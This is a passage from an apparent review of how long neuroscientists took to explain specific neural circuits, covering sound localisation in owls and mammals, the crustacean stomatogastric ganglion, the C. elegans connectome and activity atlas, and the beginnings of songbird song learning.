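Researchers who studied only owls could easily have missed this. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* criticizes researchers for often working on a single species and assuming that the result is universal, as when they treat a study of memory in mice as a study of memory in general. The article recommends testing a model in closely related species first. Owls and gerbils are only distantly related, but they face the same problem, and their circuits share coincidence detectors. Even so, a neuroscientist who fully understood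 how the owl locates sounds would probably have guessed wrong about how the gerbil represents direction.

*The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency* uses recordings from cats, kangaroo rats and gerbils to argue that the best code depends on the pitch of the sound and the size of the head. These factors may be the relevant difference, rather than whether the animal is a bird or a mammal. If so, researchers might be able to predict when an answer from one species will apply to another, but they would need to understand why the first species' circuit is built as it is, as well as how it works.

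This report therefore times the owl and mammals as separate cases, both starting in 1948. Neuroscientists explained the owl's circuit within 50 years. They still have not explained the circuit in mammals, including the humans whose hearing Jeffress set out to explain, so that case is censored at 78 years, as of 2026.

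## The crab and lobster stomach ganglion, 1960s onward

By the early 1980s neuroscientists had identified the cells of a small circuit in the stomach ganglion of crabs and lobsters and mapped their connections, but they still disagree about how much this explained. In research on sound localisation, by contrast, Jeffress had a theory 30 years before anyone found the relevant cells in an owl.

Crabs and lobsters chew their food after swallowing it. *Cancer Borealis Stomatogastric Nervous System Dissection* (Gutierrez and Grashow, 2009) describes the two main parts of the stomach. The gastric mill breaks up food with three internal teeth, and the pylorus filters it before it reaches the midgut. The neurons that drive both parts are in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 25 to 30 cells, depending on the species. The Jonah crab, which is often used in this research, has 26.

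The cells are few and easy to study. Their bodies are up to 0.15 millimetres across, large enough for an electrode to stay inside one for hours. Each neuron reaches particular stomach muscles through a particular nerve, so researchers can find the same neuron in different animals. The ganglion also keeps working in a dish of saline, producing rhythms that resemble those in a living crab, according to *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms*. A circuit that can produce a rhythm without rhythmic input is called a central pattern generator. Such circuits also drive breathing and walking.

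The stomatogastric ganglion produces two rhythms. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* gives their usual speeds. The pyloric rhythm, which works the filter, repeats about once a second and runs continuously. The gastric mill rhythm, which works the teeth, takes 6 to 10 seconds per cycle and runs only when neurons in other ganglia activate it.

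### How the pyloric rhythm arises

In each cycle of the pyloric rhythm, the two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons fire first, then the single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron, then the five to eight pyloric (PY) neurons. Another cell, the anterior burster (AB), sets the pace.

All the chemical synapses among these neurons are inhibitory, but the neurons still fire because of post-inhibitory rebound. When the inhibition of a neuron ends, its voltage overshoots the resting level and triggers a burst of spikes.

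1. The AB neuron starts a burst by itself. Electrical synapses join it to the PD neurons, so all three fire together, and they inhibit the LP and PY neurons.
2. The burst ends, the inhibition fades, and the LP neuron rebounds.
3. The PY neurons rebound a little later. They inhibit the LP neuron strongly, which helps to end its burst.
4. The AB neuron bursts again, and the cycle repeats.

The LP neuron fires before the PY neurons partly because the pacemaker cells release different chemicals. The AB neuron's glutamate wears off quickly, while the PD neurons' acetylcholine lasts longer. The LP neuron receives mainly glutamate and the PY neurons mainly acetylcholine, so the LP neuron can fire sooner.

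The times below are averages from 99 lobsters. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) judged model circuits against these averages.

| Neurons | Burst starts | Burst lasts |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 s | 0.58 s |
| LP | 0.80 s | 0.40 s |
| PY | 1.14 s | 0.53 s |
| PD again | 1.51 s | 0.58 s |

The phases overlap slightly. On these averages, the PY neurons are still firing for about 0.16 seconds after the next PD burst has begun.

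The gastric mill rhythm is harder to explain than the pyloric rhythm because it has no equivalent of the AB neuron, which can produce a rhythm on its own. The gastric mill's two phases, in which the teeth move forward and then back, arise from the way the neurons inhibit one another and recover.

### Dating the wiring diagram

Neuroscientists were recording from the crayfish's stomatogastric ganglion in the 1960s. Many researchers believed they could explain a behaviour once they had identified all the neurons in its circuit and the connections between them. D. M. Maynard's 1972 paper *Simpler networks* made the ganglion look like a good place to try this, because its cells produced a complicated rhythm and researchers could record more than spikes from them. Researchers were asking how these cells produce the rhythm by 1972.

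Researchers had reached the second milestone, identifying the cells, by 1974. The University of Hawaii's *About Stomatogastric Alternative Nomenclatures* traces the neurons' modern names to two papers from that year, by Maynard and Dando and by Mulloney and Selverston. The wiring is harder to date. Selverston and Mulloney's *Organization of the stomatogastric ganglion of the spiny lobster* (1974) covered much of it, but 1982 is a safer date for the pyloric circuit. That year, Judith Eisen and Eve Marder published connections they had worked out by disabling chosen neurons. This method let them separate the synapses of the AB neuron from those of the PD neurons, which are hard to tell apart because the cells fire together.

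The same technique made causal tests possible. In 1980, Allen Selverston and J. P. Miller published experiments in which they removed single pyloric neurons. In 1987, Scott Hooper and Marder reported a particularly clear test using proctolin, a neuromodulator that speeds up slow pyloric rhythms, but only to about one cycle per second. An isolated AB neuron treated with proctolin reached two or three cycles per second, while isolated PD neurons did not respond. Hooper and Marder then killed the PD neurons one at a time in otherwise intact circuits and found that these neurons had been slowing the AB neuron through the electrical synapses.

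Even so, Selverston (1980), one of the field's leaders, thought it unlikely in *Are central pattern generators understandable?* that the techniques of the day would ever yield a complete understanding of any but the simplest pattern generators. His main concern was that researchers could not find all the neurons involved. This was hardly a problem in the stomatogastric ganglion, where almost every neuron takes part in one or both rhythms, but his other complaints applied there too. Experimenters' data were usually too incomplete to test a specific model, so they made up explanations afterwards, which usually turned out to be wrong. Modellers filled the gaps with assumptions. Selverston wanted researchers to characterise every cell, map the connections, and then analyse how the synapses behave and interact.

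### What the diagram left out

A wiring diagram shows which neurons inhibit which, but the order of the pyloric phases also depends on how fast each synapse's effect wears off and how fast each neuron rebounds from inhibition. In 1996, Marder, A. A. Sharp and F. K. Skinner published an experiment in which they joined two neurons from the ganglion that do not normally connect. They used a dynamic clamp, a computer that injects current into a living cell as if the cell had an extra synapse or ion channel (a pore that lets current through its membrane). The computer made each neuron inhibit the other, so they fired alternately. Changing the strength of the artificial synapses or the amount of one membrane current changed the length of the cycle a great deal, even though the wiring diagram stayed the same.

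Several pairs of neurons in the ganglion are connected by both an electrical synapse, which tends to make them fire together, and an inhibitory synapse, which tends to make them fire at different times. The inhibition is usually stronger, so the neurons alternate. Some neuromodulators shift the balance so that one neuron excites the other instead. A diagram of such a pair therefore doesn't show whether the two cells will fire together or in turn.

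The division into a pyloric circuit and a gastric mill circuit is also partly a convenience for researchers. The inferior cardiac and ventricular dilator neurons are active in both rhythms, and many others can switch between them. In 2013 Gabrielle Gutierrez, Timothy O'Leary and Marder simulated a fast pair and a slow pair of neurons with a fifth neuron connected to both. They could switch the fifth neuron from one rhythm to the other by changing the electrical synapses, the chemical synapses onto it, or the inhibition within each pair. An experimenter who saw only the switch would not know which of these had changed.

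Neuromodulators have the broadest effects, because they can alter every neuron and synapse in the ganglion. The neurons that project into the ganglion contain more than 15 of them, and others arrive in the blood. They can silence a synapse, strengthen one that had no effect before, or make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts. One neuron, the pyloric suppressor, can shut down the two stomach rhythms and the oesophagus's rhythm, and recruit some of their neurons into a single new rhythm. Marder's chapter in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* credits her with helping to show that circuits are not hard-wired, because neuromodulators can change them.

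An electron microscope cannot show which cells a neuromodulator acts on, because many of these chemicals drift through the tissue instead of crossing a synapse. Applying one to the ganglion in a dish doesn't settle the question either. Several neurons that release proctolin evoke different rhythms, partly because they also release other chemicals. A neuromodulator's effect can also depend on the animal's condition. *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*, a recent study of the Jonah crab, links hormones that vary with feeding to changes in how the gastric mill circuit responds to a neuromodulator.

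These gaps also exist in other animals. In the vertebrate retina, certain cells release dopamine around dawn, which closes electrical synapses on the pathway from the rods, the receptors used for night vision. The retina then relies less on the rods, although its cells are in the same places. Researchers with a connectome of the retina, or of the worm *C. elegans*, would also need recordings of activity and measurements of modulation to work out what the circuit is doing at a given moment.

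### Twenty million model circuits

Prinz and colleagues tried different sets of synaptic strengths and cell properties on a computer and found that a great many of them produced the rhythm. Researchers therefore could not deduce the missing numbers from the rhythm alone.

They reduced the pyloric circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. One model neuron represented the pacemaker (the AB and PD neurons together), one the LP neuron and one all the PY neurons. Each synapse could have one of five strengths, from zero to a level that almost completely controlled the receiving cell, with a sixth option for the three synapses onto the PY neuron. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of the LP neuron and six of the PY neuron, which differed in how much current their ion channels could carry.

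The total follows from multiplying the options:

- 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations of neurons
- 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synaptic strengths
- 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits

Simulating and classifying all the circuits took several months on a cluster of computers. The neurons fired bursts in the right order in 4,047,375 circuits, or 20%. The researchers then applied a stricter test, which required 15 features, such as the length of the cycle and the gaps between bursts, to fall within two standard deviations of the average in the 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

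The surviving versions of the model included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested. The seventh, from the LP neuron to the PY neuron, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit for how easily current flows) in only 0.1% of them. That synapse is also weak in real lobsters, which is some evidence that the model captured how the circuit works.

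Rhythms vary fairly widely among normal lobsters, so the surviving circuits might have had different components because their rhythms differed. To check, the researchers picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and found 534, 633 and 207 others, respectively, that came within 10% of them on all 15 features. Most synapses still varied over the whole range, but the pacemaker did not, because its own speed largely determines the speed of the rhythm.

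Different settings can produce the same rhythm, as an invented and much simplified example shows. Suppose the LP neuron starts to fire after two delays, the time its inhibition takes to fade and the time the neuron then takes to rebound. In one lobster these are 120 and 100 milliseconds, and in another they are 40 and 180. Both LP neurons start firing 220 milliseconds after the pacemaker stops, which is about the average in real animals. The rhythm depends only on the sum of the delays, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other. The real circuit has many more parts that can compensate for one another, but only within limits, since four out of five model circuits failed even the loose test.

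Real lobsters may not differ as much as the models do. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich challenged the conclusion that evolution builds circuits with such variable settings, and questioned whether searching a database of models is a suitable way to find out. Prinz and colleagues had themselves noted that they tested each circuit under only one set of conditions, and that also requiring it to respond properly to neuromodulators might eliminate many of the circuits that had passed.

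Measurements support at least part of their conclusion. Membrane currents in the same identified neuron differ severalfold between animals. *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) then reported experiments in which synapses could make up for differences in how excitable the neurons were. This is good evidence that compensation happens, though it doesn't show that living lobsters use anything like the full range in the models.

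Modellers have since asked which settings matter most. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) built 100 models of the pyloric circuit with similar rhythms but widely different settings. The rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own currents. If that holds in the animal, even a wiring diagram with every synapse measured perfectly would omit the currents to which the rhythm is more sensitive.

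### Loosely tuned shapes

The neurons' shapes also turned out to vary. Neuroscientists had often assumed that a neuron grows in a way that saves wiring and keeps delays short, and that precise branching matters for what it computes. *Sloppy morphological tuning in identified neurons of the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion*, published in 2017, tested these assumptions by filling 16 neurons from Jonah crabs with dye and tracing their branches. The sample included four neurons of each of four types, so the researchers could compare the same neuron in different animals.

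One lateral gastric neuron, which takes part in chewing, had about 10 millimetres of branches, not counting its axon, while another had 49 millimetres. The LP neurons had between 499 and 2,015 branch points. The researchers compared the neurons with artificial trees designed to economise on wiring and found that the real ones used more wiring than necessary. The branches seemed to spread to fill the available space.

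A neuron can probably tolerate this because the signals between stomatogastric neurons are mostly slow changes in voltage, which weaken little as they travel along the branches. A synapse's distance from the cell body therefore makes little difference. The finding may not extend to neurons that depend on precise timing, such as those in the owl's delay lines, where an extra millimetre of fibre would change the result.

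### How well the circuit is understood

There is a strong case that researchers understand where the pyloric circuit's rhythm comes from. The AB neuron sets the pace, inhibition holds back the other cells, and those cells fire in sequence because they recover at different rates. Selverston himself became more optimistic, writing in *Invertebrate central pattern generator circuits* (2010) that researchers had described a reasonable number of these circuits well enough to allow a mechanistic explanation.

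Models of the ganglion have also predicted new results. One model implied that a particular synapse lets the pyloric circuit control the speed of the gastric mill rhythm and makes each chewing cycle start in step with a pyloric cycle. Marlene Bartos and colleagues confirmed both predictions in living circuits in 1999. Two years later, Andrew Swensen and Marder used the dynamic clamp to imitate proctolin's effect in just the two neurons that responded only to proctolin. This turned the rhythm produced by another neuromodulator into the rhythm produced by proctolin.

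If explaining one part of the ganglion's behaviour is enough, 1999 is a reasonable date for the fifth milestone, computation explained. That would put the explanation 17 years after the 1982 wiring diagram and at least 27 years after the question, which may be older than Maynard's 1972 paper.

*Intrinsic noise reveals the stability of a neuronal network*, a recent study that used the dynamic clamp to alter synapses, describes the origin of the rhythm as "still not rigorously understood" and says that researchers have hardly explored how stable it is. Isolated stomatogastric neurons often burst irregularly, so an account that starts with a dependable pacemaker may not fully explain why the whole circuit is regular.

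A more serious difficulty is predicting what an individual circuit will do in new conditions. The LP neurons of the two invented lobsters both start after 220 milliseconds. If warmer water halves the time inhibition takes to fade but doesn't change the rebound time, the first lobster's LP neuron will start after 160 milliseconds and the second's after 200. Because the lobsters have the same wiring diagram and the same normal rhythm, nobody could have predicted this difference from either one.

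Real circuits often cope well with such changes, which makes the problem less obvious. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly and differentially to extreme extracellular pH* compared the stomach circuit with the one that drives the crab's heart. Both tolerated a wide range of acidity, but they responded differently, in ways that a wiring diagram does not show. In *The complexity of small circuits*, Daur, Nadim and Bucher (2016) explain that measuring more parts may not be enough, because synapses, membrane currents, neuromodulators and slower changes in gene expression all affect one another. Researchers therefore cannot work out the effect of each separately and add them up.

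Some recent models try to include these interactions. *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate to produce robust and modulable neuronal function* combines neuromodulation with a mechanism by which neurons regulate their own activity, and applies both to a five-neuron network with a fast and a slow rhythm. The model shows how a circuit could remain stable and still be able to change, but it cannot yet predict what a particular crab's ganglion will do when the water warms. If understanding the circuit requires such predictions, the case is unresolved and therefore censored in 2026, at least 54 years after the question and 44 years after the wiring diagram.

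## The worm's wiring diagram and its behaviour, 1963 onward

In 1963 Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, England, sent for a culture of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm that is a millimetre long and feeds on bacteria in soil and rotting plants. Its entire nervous system has 302 neurons, about ten times as many as the crab's stomach circuit. Brenner's group published a map of these neurons in 1986. Researchers soon used the map to explain how the worm escapes from a touch, but 40 years later they still cannot explain how the nervous system as a whole produces the animal's behaviour.

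### Making the map

Brenner had helped discover how genes carry information, and he wanted to study the nervous system with the same methods. He planned to find mutant worms that behaved oddly and look for what had changed in their nervous systems. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes Brenner's search for an animal that bred easily, did something interesting, and was small enough to map completely with an electron microscope. Fruit flies had too many neurons, and slime moulds had none. *C. elegans* nearly failed too, because the first specimen that the technician Nichol Thomson sliced was a dormant larva, which has an impenetrable skin. Brenner asked him to try again, and an adult worm gave clear pictures.

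*Introduction to C. elegans* dates Brenner's final choice of the worm to 1965. He published his programme in 1973, the date used here for the first milestone, "question posed". He divided the problem into how genes specify the structure of a nervous system and how that structure produces behaviour, and only the second question is about circuits.

Thomson cut the worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick, so a whole worm sliced crosswise would yield about 20,000. John White, a physics graduate, joined in 1969 to trace the neurons from slice to slice by computer. The laboratory's computer filled a room but had only 64 kilobytes of memory and no operating system, so the group had to write one. White got his tracing program to work, but the computer was not powerful enough to trace the worm's neurons with it.

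White and another technician, Eileen Southgate, therefore did most of the tracing by hand. According to *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986), they worked from about 8,000 photographic prints. They wrote a coloured number on each fibre and carried it from print to print. If two fibres turned out to be branches of one cell, they had to replace one set of numbers with the other. They then followed each fibre again and listed its synapses. Every synapse should have appeared in the lists for both cells it joined, so they rechecked any that appeared only once.

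No single series of slices covered a whole worm, so the group pieced the map together from several animals, including a male for one stretch of the body. They could do this because the same neurons appear in nearly the same places in every worm. They counted about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 synapses onto muscles and 600 electrical synapses. Emmons reports that biologists who later made neurons glow in living worms found only one mistake in the tracing.

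The mapping took 15 years from White's arrival by Emmons's count, and 13 according to OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate the worm. Brenner submitted the paper in August 1984. At 450 pages, it was 350 over the Royal Society's limit, and the society had to find extra money to print it. But most of the delay came from tracing by hand. Once Emmons's group had the software, they needed two years to finish mapping the male's tail, whereas similar work had previously taken more than a decade.

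The 1986 map was not quite complete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's underside. According to Einstein Magazine, Emmons's group published the first complete wiring diagram of any animal in 2019. Still, most of the 1986 map has held up, so 1986 is a fair date for the third milestone, wiring established.

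### Backing away from a touch

A worm crawls backwards if a researcher strokes its head with an eyebrow hair, and forwards if the hair touches its tail. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston, who worked in Brenner's laboratory, noticed a set of neurons under the skin that contained unusually large microtubules, the stiff tubes that run inside cells, and suspected that these neurons detected touch. When they killed the neurons with a laser, the worms stopped responding to the hair.

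Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985), in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, traced the rest of the circuit. It contains six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons (neurons that link other neurons) and 69 motor neurons, which control muscles. That makes 85 cells, more than a quarter of the worm's neurons. A touch on the head works like this:

1. Three of the receptors, a pair called ALM and a single cell called AVM, respond to the hair.
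2. They pass the signal to interneurons that control backward movement.
3. These interneurons activate the motor neurons for crawling backwards, which are separate from those for crawling forwards.
4. The motor neurons make the muscles contract, and other neurons inhibit the opposite side of the body, so the worm bends. The bends travel from tail to head and push it backwards.

A touch on the tail activates two other receptors, the PLM pair, which connect to the circuit for forward movement. The sixth receptor, PVM, also responds to touch, but according to *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*, the worm can escape without it, and activating it alone does not make the worm escape.

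The map was essential to this work because the worm's neurons were too small for the electrodes of the time. Chalfie used the wiring and earlier evidence to predict which interneurons controlled movement in each direction, then killed them with a laser and found that he was right. He said in Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* that without the map "we simply would not have known which cells were connected to which." Researchers also studied *Ascaris*, a 10-centimetre worm that lives in pigs. Its matching motor neurons are big enough to record from, and those recordings showed which ones excite the muscles.

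A mutant later provided another check on this account. Worms with a defect in a gene called *unc-4* swim forwards normally but curl up when touched on the head. White found that some of their motor neurons for backward movement were connected to the interneurons for forward movement, which would explain their trouble reversing.

Chalfie and Sulston had published work on the touch response by 1981, so the circuit took them about four years to explain. That is fast, but they had a map that their colleagues had been making since 1969. Counting from 1963, when Brenner sent for the worm, the explanation took 22 years. It predicts which direction the worm will move, but not how far or how fast. If the fifth milestone, computation explained, requires predicting distance and speed, its date should be later than 1985.

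The touch circuit was a favourable case because the signal takes a short route from specialised receptors to the muscles and the response is easy to see. But the worm's sense of touch involves more than this circuit. *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans* lists at least 46 neurons that probably detect touch of some kind, and a hard poke involves different neurons from a gentle stroke.

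### Why the map did not predict activity

Most of the worm's other behaviours depend on the nerve ring, a dense band of fibres in its head. Emmons says no clear circuits were visible there. The neurons have so many connections that a signal could get from almost any neuron to almost any other in a few steps, so the diagram alone does not show which route it takes.

The behaviours were also harder to describe. A worm looking for food alternates between running and turning, and it turns less often when conditions are improving. A researcher can predict that it will end up near the food but not when it will next turn. Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, made progress by studying a narrower behaviour, how a worm gradually curves towards salt. They searched the wiring diagram for paths from the neurons that detect chemicals to those that move the neck, and simplified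 the result into a minimal circuit, but this still left them with an ensemble of possible models.

A single map allows many models partly because electron microscope pictures do not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits. If a researcher knows every connection in a circuit but not the signs of ten of them, the circuit has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions. Modellers have often guessed the signs from the chemical each neuron releases. For example, *Neural Interactome*, an interactive simulation, treats synapses that use acetylcholine or glutamate as excitatory and those that use GABA as inhibitory.

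The transmitter a neuron releases does not always show whether it excites or inhibits its partner. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated a neuron called SAAD, which releases acetylcholine, and saw the activity of its partner OLL fall. OLL makes a receptor through which acetylcholine inhibits it. Another neuron, AFD, has the machinery to inhibit its partner with glutamate but excites it with a peptide, a small protein-like molecule. Counting the synapses between two cells also gives only a rough idea of how strongly one affects the other.

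Peptides cause a bigger problem because, like many of the crab's neuromodulators, they can drift to neurons that have no synapse with the sender. The 1986 paper, which Brenner co-wrote, acknowledged that some peptides act over a considerable distance and that electron micrographs would miss this signalling, though he liked to tell sceptics, "There are no other wires, we know *all* the wires!" In 2023, *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* offered a draft map of this signalling, based on which neurons make each peptide and which have receptors for it. Biologists had hardly studied several of the best-connected neurons on the new map.

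The worm's state matters too, as a crab's does. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, recorded activity across the brain during various behaviours. Some neurons changed how they represented behaviour when the animal's state changed. Assigning each neuron on the diagram a permanent job would therefore be wrong for some of these cells.

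Before 2021 it was hard to tell how much this mattered, because researchers who recorded from the whole brain at once had trouble identifying individual neurons. A team led by Eviatar Yemini then developed a way to colour-code the neurons. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, the recordings showed no correlation with the wiring diagram. Some neuroscientists could not believe it, but an independent team got the same result the following year.

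### Stimulating neurons one at a time

Those recordings showed only which neurons were active together. Randi and colleagues tested cause and effect by activating one neuron and watching the others. They engineered worms whose neurons responded to light, glowed when active, and carried coloured labels that identified them. They held each worm still and stimulated one neuron after another, 30 seconds apart, for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds each, continuing for up to 40 minutes.

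The experiment used 113 worms and covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The criteria were strict, and many other pairs gave ambiguous results. About 11% of the reliable effects were inhibitory. The true share is probably higher, since an experimenter can see inhibition only in a neuron that is already active.

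The results broadly agreed with the map. Neurons with a direct synapse were more likely to affect each other than neurons several steps apart. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some pairs with no plausible route between them showed a strong effect.

To make a fairer comparison, Randi and colleagues built a simulation from the map that let signals travel along every path, and compared its predictions with the measured responses. The predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair of neurons, giving an R² below 0, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adjusting the strengths and signs of the connections to fit the measurements helped, but agreement remained poor.

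Some of the mismatch came from peptides. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that could not properly release peptides and certain other drifting chemicals, and the responses matched the map slightly better. The neuron RID normally had strong effects on three types of cell that the simulation predicted it would not affect, and in the mutants these effects shrank or disappeared. The researchers also found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate entirely outside the wiring. Some did so in less than a second, although neuroscientists had usually thought of peptides as slower, background influences.

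The experiment has several weaknesses. The worms were immobilised, and the engineering had slowed them so much that they crawled at only 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second when free, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. The responses also varied a good deal between trials and between animals. One neuron's effect on another may have passed through several other cells, so the atlas cannot replace the wiring diagram.

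### Two later comparisons

The same Princeton laboratory then asked whether the atlas and the map at least had the same overall organisation. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) sorted 188 head neurons into communities (groups with similar patterns of connection), once using the synapses and once using the measured signals.

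| | Synapses | Measured signals |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 3,250 | 1,151 |
| Communities | 20 | 6 |
| Smallest community | 1 neuron | 17 neurons |
| Largest community | 20 neurons | 47 neurons |

Only the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, formed much the same community in both networks, probably because they have just two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. The best-connected neurons also differed, except for one pair, AVEL and AVER. A neuroscientist who looked for the important neurons by counting synapses would therefore have missed most of those with the widest effects.

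The second comparison was more encouraging. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a November 2024 preprint by Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and others, also used a simulation built on the map, but this model learned the strengths of the connections from recordings of stimulated neurons. It could use a connection only where the map had a synapse. Its predictions of how neurons in other worms would respond reached 92% of the highest accuracy possible given how reproducible the responses were.

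This is less impressive than 92% accuracy. If the average responses in one group of worms had a correlation of 0.5 with those in another group, a model that did 92% as well would have a correlation of 0.46. But no model could be expected to do much better when the worms vary this much.

The model did much worse with a scrambled map, and letting it use extra connections did not improve its predictions. The real wiring must therefore contain information about how signals travel, although the strengths of the connections have to come from recordings. The result also suggests that peptides account for a minority of the signalling in these experiments, though Creamer told The Transmitter that they may still be very important for particular pairs of neurons. Hannes Buelow of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who was not involved, thought the work could be a significant advance but said that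 only the model "knows" where the causality comes from. He suggested testing it on a part of the nervous system that biologists understand fairly well, such as the sensory system.

### Simulated worms

If a map and some recordings are enough to predict the activity of an immobilised worm, it might be possible to simulate a moving one. OpenWorm's timeline includes a 1999 model by Ferree and Lockery of how the worm moves towards chemicals, a 2002 proposal by the computer scientist David Harel to model the whole animal, and a 2009 model by Boyle and Cohen of how it crawls. Researchers reviewed the effort at the Royal Society's 2018 meeting *Connectome to behaviour*, where the organisers still described predicting the worm's behaviour from its wiring as "an enduring challenge".

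*Dynamic Worm* (Shlizerman and Kim, 2019) modelled 279 of the worm's neurons, leaving out mainly those of the pharynx, and connected them to virtual muscles and a body. Forces on the body could also affect the neurons. Injecting current into certain neurons made the virtual worm move in ways typical of a real one.

Convincing movement is weak evidence that a simulation works the way a worm does. Many different settings gave the crab's stomach circuit the same rhythm, and a worm has about ten times as many neurons for modellers to adjust. Checking the simulated neurons' activity is a better test, and researchers can now do this for some neurons. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) simulates a core group of neurons that control movement, driven by more than a hundred others. It reproduces the seemingly random switching between forward and backward movement and several statistical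 features of the real neurons' activity. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, which describes the same kind of model, stimulates the simulated neurons one at a time and compares the results with Randi and colleagues' atlas.

OpenWorm has adopted a similar check, and its *Master Reference List* names the 2023 atlas as the primary data for validating simulated brain activity. The project aims to simulate much more than crawling, and simulations remain weakest at these other behaviours. Real worms learn where they last found food, avoid solutions that have held predators, lay eggs, and choose between activities that they cannot do at the same time. The published models described here cover movement or steering towards a chemical, and none produces all of these behaviours from one nervous system.

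### Was the map worth making?

Some neuroscientists thought the map had been a disappointment because it had not led to a comprehensive model of how the worm's nervous system produced behaviour. In a 2012 debate at Columbia University, Anthony Movshon of New York University said that it had not "materially enhanced" understanding of the worm. He granted that people had built elegant experiments on it, but said that the map by itself had explained nothing and that nobody had such a model.

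Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University, who was in the audience, disagreed. She had studied the worm for more than two decades, and told Scientific American that much of what biologists knew about its rapid behaviours had come "through and with the connectome", and that her laboratory consulted the diagrams for every experiment. Researchers had used the map to study how worms respond to temperature and chemicals, mate, and lay eggs. It had also helped Shawn Xu of the University of Michigan discover four neurons that respond to light, which was surprising because the worm lives in the dark.

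Bargmann has the stronger case that the map was useful. Chalfie needed it to choose the right interneurons to kill, and Creamer's model failed when the wiring was scrambled, which shows that the real wiring is informative. Movshon was right that the map does not explain much by itself, but Bargmann did not claim that it did. In 2013 she and Eve Marder argued that knowing the connections is necessary but not sufficient. She also opposed spending huge sums on maps of larger brains, because "We are not quite good enough at reading them."

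Movshon's complaint that there is no comprehensive model is still justified. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, writes that the circuits behind the worm's behaviour remain incompletely described and that the functions of many neurons are unknown. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* also describes the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved. The case for the whole animal is therefore still unresolved (censored) in 2026, 53 years after Brenner published the question and 40 years after his group published the map.

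## How songbirds learn their song, 1976 onward

A male zebra finch sings one song throughout his adult life, which he has to learn from another male, usually his father. The worm's escape from a touch and the crab's stomach rhythms don't have to be learned, so researchers studying them could concentrate on how a finished circuit works. Researchers studying song also have to explain how practice changes the circuit. Fernando Nottebohm and his colleagues described the brain areas that control song in 1976. Fifty years later, neuroscientists can explain much of how a young bird improves, but they do not know how his brain stores the song he is copying or compares his own singing with it.

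### Memorising and practising

A zebra finch's song usually consists of three to seven distinct sounds, or syllables, each lasting 50 to 150 milliseconds, in a nearly fixed order. *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning* (Qi, 2024) divides the learning into two overlapping stages. From about 25 to 60 days after hatching, the young male listens to his tutor and memorises the song. Hearing it as few as 40 times a day can be enough. If he first hears it after this period, he never learns to sing normally. From about 40 to 90 days, he practises. He begins by babbling, moves on to recognisable but variable syllables, and ends with a song that hardly changes between performances.

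A juvenile sings tens or hundreds of thousands of songs while learning. He doesn't need food, praise or even company to keep practising, but he does need to hear himself. Masakazu Konishi showed that hearing was necessary in 1965 with white-crowned sparrows, which memorise a song months before they start to practise it. He deafened young sparrows after they had memorised a tutor's song but before they began practising, and their songs developed badly. Evidently, they needed to check their own singing against the memorised song.

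Konishi's result defined the problem but did not show where in the brain to look for the neurons. Researchers knew where to look from 1976 on, so that year is a better date for the first milestone, "question posed".

### Singing and learning to sing

The finch is convenient to study because its song areas are compact clusters of cells, and several do nothing except produce or learn song. An experimenter can therefore record from or silence an area without disturbing much else.

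| Area | Where it is | What it does for song |
|---|---|---|
| HVC (the letters are its full name) | Forebrain, in a region comparable to mammalian cortex | Sets the timing |
| RA | The same region | Drives the vocal organ and breathing |
| LMAN | The same region | Varies the song |
| Area X | Basal ganglia, structures that help animals learn movements | Adjusts the song during learning |

Two routes lead from HVC to RA. The direct one produces the song. The other, a loop, runs from HVC to Area X, through a relay in the thalamus to LMAN, and then to RA. Because both routes end at RA, the loop can alter the song the direct route produces.

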